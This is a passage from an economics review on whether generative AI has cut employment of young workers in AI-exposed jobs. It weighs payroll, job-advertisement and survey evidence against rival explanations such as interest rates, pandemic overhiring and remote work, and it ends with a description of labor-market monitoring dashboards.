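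The timing is harder to explain. The 9% estimate counts a firm as an adopter from the start, even if it first advertised an integrator job in 2025. Judging by the monthly counts, about 60% of the adopters had advertised one by mid-2024, when the fall reached 9%. Hosseini and Lichtinger also measured the change around each firm's first integrator advertisement. They found no significant decline before it and a fall of 8% two years after. Even if every firm that had adopted by mid-2024 had already reached 8%, the average fall across all adopters would be only about 5%.

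The rest of the 9% must therefore come from something that affected these firms before they advertised for integrators. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that a firm expecting software to do junior work in two years may prefer to hire fewer juniors now than to lay them off later. If so, junior employment should have fallen before the adoption date, but they found no significant decline. Another shock may instead have hit this type of firm in 2023. They tested interest rates and found that unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021 had not affected junior employment more at adopters than elsewhere. Those changes were much smaller than the increases of 2022 and 2023, so the test is limited evidence that interest rates were not the cause.

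### France, Denmark and firms that spend heavily on AI

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also find that the change has come mainly through hiring. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study covers more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap is smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people.

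Contract terminations have fallen too, and firms that report intensive AI use have about the same total employment as other firms. These results are compatible with lower hiring, since a firm that loses fewer people can hire less without shrinking. Lower turnover does not by itself explain why hiring fell most for young people in exposed jobs. Total employment covers all ages and occupations, so it could hide a fall in employment among the young. Employers may also have moved some young people to temporary contracts, which the figures for permanent hires leave out.

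Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to government records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Two years on, they found no net change in earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%, both for individual workers and for workplaces. Chatbot use was associated with changes in occupation and tasks.

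A limit of 2% for a whole workplace is compatible with larger losses among young workers. If young people in exposed jobs are a tenth of the staff and the firm employs 19% fewer of them, total employment falls only 1.9%. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect in early-career jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the American results.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, disagree with Hosseini and Lichtinger more directly, although both studies use Revelio's workforce data. They measured adoption by what 21,559 US firms spent on AI through Ramp, the payments company where two of them work. After adoption, total employment at the heaviest spenders rose about 10% and entry-level employment there rose 12%. Employment at firms that spent little did not change significantly.

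### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do already differed from other firms before adopting it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's business customers, found that the earliest adopters among US public companies were larger and more highly valued than other firms. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), firms that later adopted a coding assistant were growing faster than others before it was launched.

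Suppose firms that later adopt AI grow 6% a year and other firms 3%. AI then slows the adopters to 4%. A researcher who compares the two groups afterwards may conclude that AI creates jobs because adopters are growing faster, although it has cut their growth by two percentage points. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* separates the effect of adoption from such earlier differences in growth and finds that demand moves from entry-level coding to experienced workers, with no clear change in hiring for other junior technical jobs. This supports Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding for programmers, but not for junior staff in general.

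*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that demand for generative AI skills was higher at firms with more remote work and, within firms, in more remote jobs. If employers have cut back on remote junior staff because they are hard to train at a distance, comparing AI adopters with other firms would wrongly attribute part of that cutback to AI.

Measures of adoption are also poor. Hosseini and Lichtinger's method counts 3.7% of firms as adopters, while two-thirds of the Texas firms in a May 2026 Dallas Fed survey reported using AI, up from 40% two years earlier. Many of the firms it counts as non-adopters therefore probably use AI, for instance through employees who open a chatbot on their own. If AI cuts junior employment by 10% wherever firms use it, and half of the comparison firms use it too, the measured effect is only 5%. A similar problem could hide effects in other studies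 that find none.

Comparing AI adopters with other firms can also mislead when AI affects the firms that do not use it. Suppose an adopter wins customers from a rival and hires five people, and the rival lays off five. The gap between the firms widens by ten jobs, but total employment has not changed. This may partly explain why heavy AI spenders grow. The comparison can hide losses too. If all firms cut junior hiring equally because managers expect AI to improve, the difference between adopters and non-adopters is zero.

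Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) find in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that AI adoption by European firms raises output per worker by 4% and does not reduce employment at those firms. They conclude that AI does not replace workers in the short run. Their result applies to a firm's total staff, so it does not rule out a shift from junior to senior jobs.

### What executives report

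Researchers have also surveyed managers, who know things about their firms that data sets often miss. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment over the previous three years. Just as many reported no effect on productivity, which makes it less likely that AI was already doing much of the work that firms would otherwise have hired juniors to do.

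Such surveys report the share of firms affected, but firms differ in size. If the 10% of firms that report an effect employ 30% of workers and have cut their staff by 5%, total employment is 1.5% lower. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so they may not know how much it has changed junior staff's work.

Executives expect larger effects in the future. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most firms made only shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions. On balance, the executives expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies leaned more toward cutting routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones toward adding technical jobs. If firms carry out these plans, the effect will appear first in the mix of occupations, with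 only a small change in total employment.

Genre and Parpais report on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and firms expected the technology to reduce employment moderately over three years. They did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly, which makes it less likely that extra sales would offset the lost jobs.

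Employers' stated plans have been a poor guide to what they do. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey of 804 US hiring managers in which 78% expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In their own data, which run to early 2025, junior departures from AI-adopting firms fell relative to those from other firms.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Some companies name AI as the reason for layoffs. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. If the companies' explanations are accurate, AI accounts for about 0.3% of layoffs and dismissals.

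Companies have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Investors may welcome a company that replaces staff with software and punish one that admits to weak sales or hiring too many people in 2021. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI computing and describe the layoffs as AI-related, although no software has taken over the work. Such cuts are an effect of AI spending, but they are not evidence that AI can do the jobs.

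Other companies have reasons to understate it, such as how employees, customers or politicians might react. The count also omits reduced hiring, which seems to be the main way firms have adjusted. An employer that leaves 20 junior positions unfilled has no layoffs to announce.

Managers may also misjudge the cause of layoffs. When a translation agency loses clients to chatbots, its managers see orders fall and would probably report weak demand as the cause. If the agency doesn't use AI itself, a survey of AI adopters would miss these layoffs too.

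## Interest rates, pandemic hiring and other rival explanations

If AI is not the reason employers hire fewer young people for exposed jobs, something else must have hit those jobs harder than others, and young people harder than their older colleagues, in the years after 2021. Possible causes include higher interest rates, heavy hiring during the pandemic, school closures and the move of millions of office workers to working from home. Each could lower labor demand, which should push pay and employment down together, as software that replaces workers would. To separate these causes from AI, researchers look at when the decline began and which occupations and age groups it reached.

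### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that higher interest rates explain most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the ADP payroll records. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their evidence comes from 238 million US job advertisements collected by Lightcast.

Job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT was not released until November. By June 2023, young software engineers and customer service workers had already suffered almost half of their total job losses. Firms could hardly have replaced them with AI that quickly. OpenAI did not let companies build its chatbot model into their own software until March 2023, and did not sell a version with data protections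 for businesses until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of large US firms used AI to produce goods or services.

If interest rates were the cause, the decline should be worst in industries that depend on cheap capital, and it should affect senior as well as junior jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet find evidence of both. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to capital costs, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel, and junior ones stabilized sooner. Advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more than those for other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible.

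The payroll researchers replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. On average, jobs more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but involves little work that a language model can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then split occupations at the median sensitivity to rates. In both halves, young people's employment fell more in the most AI-exposed jobs than in the average job.

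The August 2026 revision of the payroll study also tested this with a regression. For each of about 600 occupations, it calculated the percentage change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026, then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. It repeated the comparison among occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table gives the gap in employment growth, in percentage points, for two sets of firms.

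| Held constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Among firms in the data since 2018, controlling for interest rates changes the estimate by a tenth of a point. This is not strong evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the control may not measure the right thing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on estimates of rate sensitivity that come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods industries. Those estimates also do not distinguish young workers from older ones. Suppose higher rates eliminated 10% of young programmers'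 jobs because software firms had come to depend on cheap funding. If programmers' jobs had been insensitive to rates in earlier decades, the whole loss would still look like an effect of AI after applying the control.

Both sides rely on research by Zens and co-authors. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate increases hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. Those tasks are probably the routine ones that earlier machines could do, which overlap only partly with what language models can do.

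The two sides disagree less about timing. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier losses at least partly to causes other than AI. Interest rates are a weaker explanation after 2024, because they leveled off and then fell while the gap kept widening. But the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in a job can keep falling for several years after hiring drops, as workers turn 26 and fewer new hires replace them, so the widening gap is good evidence against the interest-rate explanation only if hiring should have recovered by then.

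### Signs of decline before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the share of workers claiming benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups. Workers in AI-exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk of claiming benefits than workers in fields like construction, and their advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when many of them could work from home. The advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. But the risk in exposed occupations rose mainly before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off at about its pre-pandemic level.

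They also tested interest rates, and the result seems to contradict the payroll study. When they ignored rates, AI exposure had a large and highly significant effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but the extra effect after ChatGPT disappeared when they let the effect of exposure vary with the Fed's main rate.

The payroll study controls for interest rates using a separate estimate of each occupation's sensitivity to them, while Frank and colleagues test whether the gap between exposed and other occupations moved with the Fed's rate. That rate climbed steeply in the months around ChatGPT's release, so its path closely resembles a simple before-and-after indicator for the release. The rate fits the data better than that indicator does because claims rose before November 2022 and not much afterwards. Any other force that built up during 2022, such as the end of the pandemic hiring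 boom, would fit nearly as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the trouble began before ChatGPT's release than that interest rates caused it.

The two studies also measure different things. People usually have to lose a job before they can claim unemployment insurance, while the ADP decline comes mostly from people who were never hired. Using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, Frank and colleagues found that graduates from 2021 onward entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. That gap opened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so at least part of the entry-level decline predates it.

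They also used university syllabi to measure how much students' coursework overlaps with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found jobs faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations earned more in their first job. This is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand for their skills. But the analysis leaves out anyone who found no job within three years, and the salaries are Revelio's predictions.

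Frank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's release is a poor natural experiment, because models improved continuously and employers base hiring on both the AI available today and the AI they expect. This weakens the evidence against AI as an explanation as well as the evidence for it. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024, and suggests that the May 2025 release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would be a better starting date. If AI began to matter only then, the lack of a break in November 2022 is to be expected, and the LinkedIn data, which end in December 2024, would miss the effect entirely.

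### Pandemic overhiring

If pandemic overhiring were the whole explanation, exposed jobs should have lost what they had gained and then stabilized.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the firms they could follow from 2018. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. By November 2022 relative employment was back to roughly its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 17 points below that. The end of the boom can therefore explain much of the early decline that Frank and colleagues document, but not the losses since ChatGPT's release.

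However, the 13 points are not a clean measure of overhiring. The gain peaked in mid-2020, when hotels and restaurants were cutting staff, so much of it probably reflects losses in less exposed jobs. Technology firms did much of their heavy hiring later.

Overhiring can also push the number of young workers below normal for a while. Suppose a firm of 200 people hires ten 22-year-olds a year to replace ten older people who leave, so it normally has 40 workers aged 22 to 25. In 2021 it hires 20. In 2023 it hires nobody, which brings it back to 200 people, and then it returns to hiring ten a year. In 2025 and 2026 it has only 30 workers aged 22 to 25.

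| End of year | Graduates hired that year | Total staff | Staff aged 22–25 | Staff aged 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 200 | 40 | 50 |
| 2021 | 20 | 210 | 50 | 50 |
| 2023 | 0 | 200 | 40 | 50 |
| 2025 | 10 | 200 | 30 | 60 |
| 2026 | 10 | 200 | 30 | 60 |
| 2027 | 10 | 200 | 40 | 50 |

The firm has the right number of staff from the end of 2023, but in 2025 and 2026 it has 25% fewer young workers than normal because the large class of 2021 has turned 26 and no longer counts as young. A decline that continues into 2026 therefore does not rule out overhiring as the cause.

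The example also predicts a surplus of workers aged 26 to 30 in 2025 and 2026, but there is none in the ADP records. Employment in that age group grew about 5 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, though the difference is not statistically significant. Some of the people hired in the boom have surely left, which would shrink the surplus. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate for the youngest workers. Leaving out technology firms, the employers best known for overhiring, reduces it only slightly. If the overhiring explanation is right, hiring should recover and the gap should start to close within a year or two.

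### Schooling and jobs that need a degree

School and university closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared than earlier ones. Employers would then want fewer of them, even for work that AI cannot do. Education makes the most difference of the controls in the payroll study. Comparing only jobs with similar shares of college graduates reduces the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3. With these controls, the data are consistent with both no effect of AI and one as large as the original estimate.

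Controlling for education could hide part of AI's effect on employment. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so AI may be reducing demand for young graduates because of what they studied. Suppose AI cuts young people's employment by 18% in graduate jobs and has no effect on other jobs. AI exposure scores and college shares both identify the graduate jobs imperfectly. A regression that includes both will split the 18% decline between them, and the part assigned to college share will look unrelated to AI. The regression could split the decline the same way if poor schooling had caused all of it.

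Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range. The effect is closer to 18 points if the college share mostly reflects work that AI can automate, and closer to 9 if it reflects separate problems among graduates. Among firms in the data since 2021, the range is wider, from 19 points to 6.

Few jobs can help researchers separate AI's effects from other problems facing graduates. No occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has a college share above 35%, so researchers have no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference by exposure. This could mean that AI affected all such jobs or that graduates had a problem unrelated to AI.

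Evidence from occupations with few graduates points more clearly to AI. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, and the divergence extended to workers as old as 30. Poor university teaching cannot explain that pattern. Researchers could also follow each graduating class over time. If schooling is to blame, the classes that lost the most teaching should keep lagging as they age, while later classes recover. Later classes should do no better if the cause is AI.

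### Remote work

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation because workers exposed to AI also tend to be exposed to remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations between AI exposure and the share of job advertisements that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. Software developers and management consultants rank high on both measures, while electricians and janitors rank low.

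In their model, a junior worker takes up some of a senior colleague's time and is worth hiring partly because of what he or she will learn. Suppose a junior costs $60,000, produces $70,000 worth of work and takes 10% of the time of a senior whose time is worth $120,000. The firm loses $2,000 in the first year and expects to earn it back later. If remote supervision takes 20% of the senior's time, the firm loses $14,000. If juniors also learn more slowly at home, the firm waits longer for the benefit and may prefer someone already trained.

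This explanation predicts that hiring should shift away from juniors in remote jobs that AI can't do, and hold up in on-site jobs exposed to AI. It also predicts lower pay for juniors and higher pay for seniors. Lambert and Schindler tested it with 243 million records of new hires from Revelio and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. The table shows how much the junior share of new hires fell, in percentage points, for each standard-deviation increase in exposure.

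| Exposure to | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

When estimated separately, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI appear equally harmful to junior workers. When both are in the same regression, remote work keeps most of its estimated effect, while the estimated effect of AI shrinks by more than two-thirds. The gap in starting pay between senior and junior workers also widened with exposure to remote work but not with exposure to AI.

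A correlation of 0.77 means that remote work accounts for roughly 59% of the variation in AI exposure (0.77²). The joint estimates depend on the remaining 41%, which comes from jobs where the two measures disagree. Lawyers, for example, rank higher for remote work than for AI, while receptionists rank higher for AI. Forked Lightning explains the result by saying that junior hiring fell more in jobs like lawyer than in jobs like receptionist.

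The payroll study's findings conflict with Lambert and Schindler's. In the ADP records, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap for the most exposed jobs shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. When they ran a regression as close as possible to Lambert and Schindler's on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

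The different results therefore probably come from the data. Revelio classifies people as junior from their job titles and work histories, while the payroll study uses age, so a 24-year-old with a senior title counts as young in the payroll study but not as junior in Revelio. Online profiles also tend to overrepresent white-collar workers, and on-site clerical workers are the group that could best help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. The ADP sample is biased toward large US firms. Timing may matter too, because the ADP records run to June 2026, when AI tools were much better and more common than during most of the period Lambert and Schindler's data cover.

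Another possible reason is that the remote-work measure is more accurate than the AI measure. It counts what employers offered, while the AI scores are estimates of what models could do. When two causes are closely correlated, a regression tends to attribute the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations in which only AI affected junior hiring and the AI scores contained random errors. Even when half the variation in the scores was noise, the regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in only 4.8% of the trials.

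They also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms of similar exposure that had not. The remote firms later shifted about one percentage point more of their hiring and advertising away from juniors. This is direct evidence that remote work matters, but the effect is small compared with the 8 to 11 point fall in the junior share of hires since 2019 in all four countries. Firms also choose whether to offer remote work, possibly for reasons that themselves affect junior hiring.

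Research on individual workers suggests that remote work discourages firms from hiring inexperienced people. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed post by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), describes a Fortune 500 company where people who sat near their colleagues received more feedback and mentoring. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After they reopened, it resumed hiring them, except on teams spread over several locations.

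Emanuel and co-authors estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young college graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. The rate for graduates under 29 rose only modestly, from an average of 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% from 2022 to 2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points. The New York Fed (2026) puts unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.6% in March 2026, two points higher than in March 2019. Remote work had been common for years by 2026 and had not suddenly spread further, so it explains the level of graduate unemployment better than a recent increase.

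Other household survey results also point to remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work. In *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, Tedeschi (2026) compared the employment of recent graduates with that of mid-career workers since 2023 and found a strong effect from remote work and a weaker one from AI.

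Remote work and AI may also act in sequence. Deming argues that remote work turned office routines into tickets, shared documents and message threads, which software can read. It also let firms recruit experienced people who live far away, so juniors faced more competition before AI could do any of their work. *Organizational Technology Ladders* finds evidence for part of this sequence. Firms with more remote work in 2021 and 2022 hired more people with technology skills, and those skills made it easier to adopt generative AI later. If remote work led firms to adopt AI, controlling for remote work removes some of AI's effect from the estimate.

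### Taxes, offshoring and computing graduates

From 2022, a US tax rule stopped firms from deducting research spending, including the cost of writing software, in full in the year they spent it. Under the old rule, a firm that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the cost that year, it has a taxable profit of $800,000 and, at a 21% rate, owes $168,000 that it does not have. The start date fits, and the rule would have lowered demand for developers. But it should have affected developers of every age, and it gave employers no reason to cut customer service agents. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap has kept widening since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the rule an unlikely cause because the decline remains when they exclude computer occupations or technology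 firms.

Firms may also have moved junior office work to cheaper countries after learning to manage people remotely. US data would then show lower employment, lower pay and steady output, just as they would if software did the work. The main evidence against offshoring as the whole cause is that young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that must be done on site. Offshoring could still have played a large role in programming or accounting, where someone abroad can do the same work, and payroll records of US workers don't cover staff hired elsewhere.

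The growing number of computing graduates is different because it raises labor supply. With β = 1 and δ = 0.5, 20% more people offering to work as programmers would lower pay by 13% and raise employment by 13%. If pay did not adjust, employers would keep the same number of programmers and the additional graduates would have to look for other work. Neither case produces the fall in employment that the ADP records show.

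More graduates can still make the job market look worse in other data. Suppose there used to be 100 computing graduates and 80 found programming jobs. If there are now 130 graduates and still 80 jobs, only 62% find one, although demand has not changed. This could partly explain why *Graduating into Disruption* reports that fewer graduates with AI-exposed majors find work at first, and why Frank and colleagues find that recent classes enter exposed jobs at a lower rate.

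### A general slowdown in hiring

US employers have hired less since 2022 but laid off few people. This affects people looking for their first job much more than those who already have one. Iscenko and Curto Millet give the example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it stops hiring for a year and lays off nobody, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds falls by 25%, while the older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them as others age out.

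A hiring slowdown can produce a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs even if it hits both equally. Suppose people enter accounting at 22 and warehouse work at 18, and employers in both fields cut hiring by 20% for three and a half years. In accounting, the cut affects seven-eighths of the 22- to 25-year age range, so the group shrinks by 17.5%. In warehouse work, nobody hired during the slowdown has turned 22 yet, so the group does not shrink. This would produce a gap nearly as large as the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, without any effect from AI.

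In practice, people join and leave both kinds of job at many ages, which makes the effect smaller. The example also implies that 18- to 21-year-olds in warehouse work should lose as much as young accountants, but in the payroll study exposed jobs did worse at that age too.

In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens estimate how much of young people's losses between April 2023 and December 2025 came from the slowdown. They relate the employment of individuals in the monthly household survey to five factors, including job openings in their state and job ads seeking AI skills. The employment rate of recent college graduates fell by 3.23 percentage points. Fewer job openings predict a fall of 2.64 points, and growth in ads seeking AI skills predicts a fall of 0.79. Their unemployment rate rose by 1.98 points, compared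 with predicted increases of 2.20 from fewer openings and 1.68 from growth in AI ads.

Rodgers and Kassens conclude that the business cycle did most of the damage to employment and that AI added to it, particularly for new graduates. Their estimates support this only loosely. They imply that a shrinking manufacturing sector raised graduates' employment rate by 2.22 points, for no obvious reason, and all five factors together predict a fall of only 1.06 points, a third of the actual fall. The AI factor also measures demand for people with AI skills, not automation. If a firm stops advertising junior jobs because a chatbot does the work, the method counts this as fewer job openings, not as an effect of AI. The finding that openings matter most is therefore compatible with a larger role for AI than estimated.

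The Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* offers a simpler argument for a general cause. Unemployment among 15- to 18-year-olds has risen 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points for recent graduates, yet no more than 8% of employed teenagers work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Most work in restaurants, shops, entertainment and health care, so AI can hardly explain the rise in their unemployment. However, the share of teenagers with jobs rose sharply after the pandemic and has only fallen back to its earlier level, while the share of 22- to 25-year-olds with jobs barely regained its earlier level before falling again. The teenage data therefore show that youth unemployment can rise without AI, but not that this is what happened to young graduates.

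The starting date also exaggerates the slowdown. Unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds was 5.5% in spring 2023, the lowest in 54 years, and reached 8.2% in December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Some of that rise would have happened in any return to normal. But the slowdown does not explain why young people's employment in the ADP records grew in jobs less exposed to AI while it fell in more exposed ones.

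None of the rival explanations accounts for steady base pay better than AI does, because all of them should lower the pay of young workers in exposed jobs unless pay is slow to adjust. The table shows the changes each one predicts for those workers, relative to young people in other jobs.

| Rival explanation | Pay | Employment | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | down | down | Fits the decline in 2022 and 2023. Fits the later widening poorly, and the main test uses a weak control. |
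| Pandemic overhiring | down | down | Explains the losses before ChatGPT. Could explain some later ones, but the expected surplus of 26- to 30-year-olds is missing. |
| Weaker schooling | down | down | Could explain up to half of the gap or more. Cannot be separated from AI in graduate jobs, and does not fit jobs that few graduates do. |
| Remote work | down for juniors, up for seniors | down for juniors | Strong in online profiles and job advertisements, weak in payroll records. May also have helped firms adopt AI. |
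| 2022 tax rule | down | down | Unlikely as a main cause, because the gap remains without computer jobs or technology firms. |
| Offshoring | down | down | Possible in programming and accounting. Does not explain losses in on-site jobs. |
| More computing graduates | down | up, or no change if pay is slow to adjust | Cannot explain fewer jobs, but can explain why a smaller share of graduates find one. |
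| General hiring slowdown | down | down | Explains much of why young people suffer most. Explains less of the gap between exposed and other jobs. |

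## Early warning of large-scale automation

The employment losses that AI might explain are still concentrated among young people in office jobs. Governments and central banks would want to know early about automation broad enough to change wages and employment across the whole economy. The same wage and employment data could give some warning, but each series reacts at a different time, is published with a different delay, and contains noise that can hide a real change for months or years.

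### The likely order of signals

Suppose a company employs 1,000 programmers, and 200 of them leave each year. It advertises about 17 replacement jobs a month and takes two months to fill each one. In January it decides that, with AI, it can manage with 950 programmers, and it plans to get there without layoffs. It advertises a quarter fewer jobs from January, so its hiring falls by a quarter from March. It has only 1.7% fewer programmers by the end of June, and 5% fewer by the end of the following February.

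Hiring records suggest that the real sequence has been similar. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employers hired fewer 22- to 24-year-olds immediately after ChatGPT's release. The drop in hiring was the main cause of the job losses that followed. After adjustment for other influences, employment in this age group fell 12% over ten quarters. Some of these trends may have begun before ChatGPT.

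The table lists the signals in the order they should appear if AI began to replace labor broadly. The delays are approximate and apply to the United States unless the table names another country.

| Signal | When it should move | Delay before the data appear | Main noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | first, sometimes before AI does any of the work | days or weeks from private companies, five weeks for official vacancies | changes in how employers advertise and in how many people quit |
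| Hiring of entrants | a month or two later | six weeks in ADP payroll records, many months in government records | graduation season, small groups |
| Starting pay | after hiring, or hardly at all if pay is sticky | weeks for advertised pay, about a year for the employer survey | changes in the mix of jobs |
| Headcount | over one to several years | a week for national totals, six weeks by occupation at ADP, three months in Norway | workers aging out of the young group, firms missing from the sample |
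| Unemployment | after hiring falls, if people keep looking for work | a week after the month ends | small samples, people who take other jobs or stop looking |
| Labor's share of income | gradually, and hard to see for years | five weeks after the quarter, followed by revisions | recessions, profit margins |

The fastest signals of large-scale automation are also the least specific to it. Job postings, for example, fall in any slowdown. A fall in labor's share of income while output rises is much harder to attribute to a recession, but waiting for that evidence delays the warning by several years in exchange for more certainty.

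### The monitors now running

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes three public dashboards that the lab launched in June 2026. One of them, the Canaries Dashboard, continues the lab's ADP payroll study and covers about 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations. Between November 2022 and April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds shrank 3.8% a year in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment grew 1.1% a year in the most exposed jobs and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

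In July 2026, employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with an annual decline, according to a post by ADP's chief economist on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard. The decline was slightly slower than the average since 2022, so it was not accelerating.

The dashboard includes only firms with five years of records, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab moves this five-year window forward each month. By the end of 2027 the window will begin after ChatGPT's release, so the dashboard will lose the starting point for its main comparison unless the lab changes the rule.

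A second dashboard, the Transformation Tracker, is designed to detect explosive economic growth driven by AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes how it classifies 12 national series, including output growth, productivity growth, real interest rates and capital's share of income. For each series, the researchers estimate a trend and its usual fluctuations from data up to 2019, then simulate the later data as if the trend had stopped in 2010. A series counts as mild evidence of transformation if its latest one-year average is above 80% of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is above 95%.

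On July 1, 2026, two series counted as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The six strong or mild series were in the top fifth, compared with about 2.4 of the 12 expected by chance. But the two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were rising long before generative AI. The lab deliberately counts persistent trends as evidence. Output growth, labor productivity growth and total factor productivity growth (growth in output that extra workers and machines cannot explain) were all neutral.

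The third dashboard, the Adoption Monitor, collects surveys of how many people and firms use AI. Private companies run similar trackers. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows job postings and employment by exposure to AI, and separates junior from senior postings. It reports that sorting jobs by what AI could do gives different results from sorting firms by whether they use AI.

### Norway's monthly index

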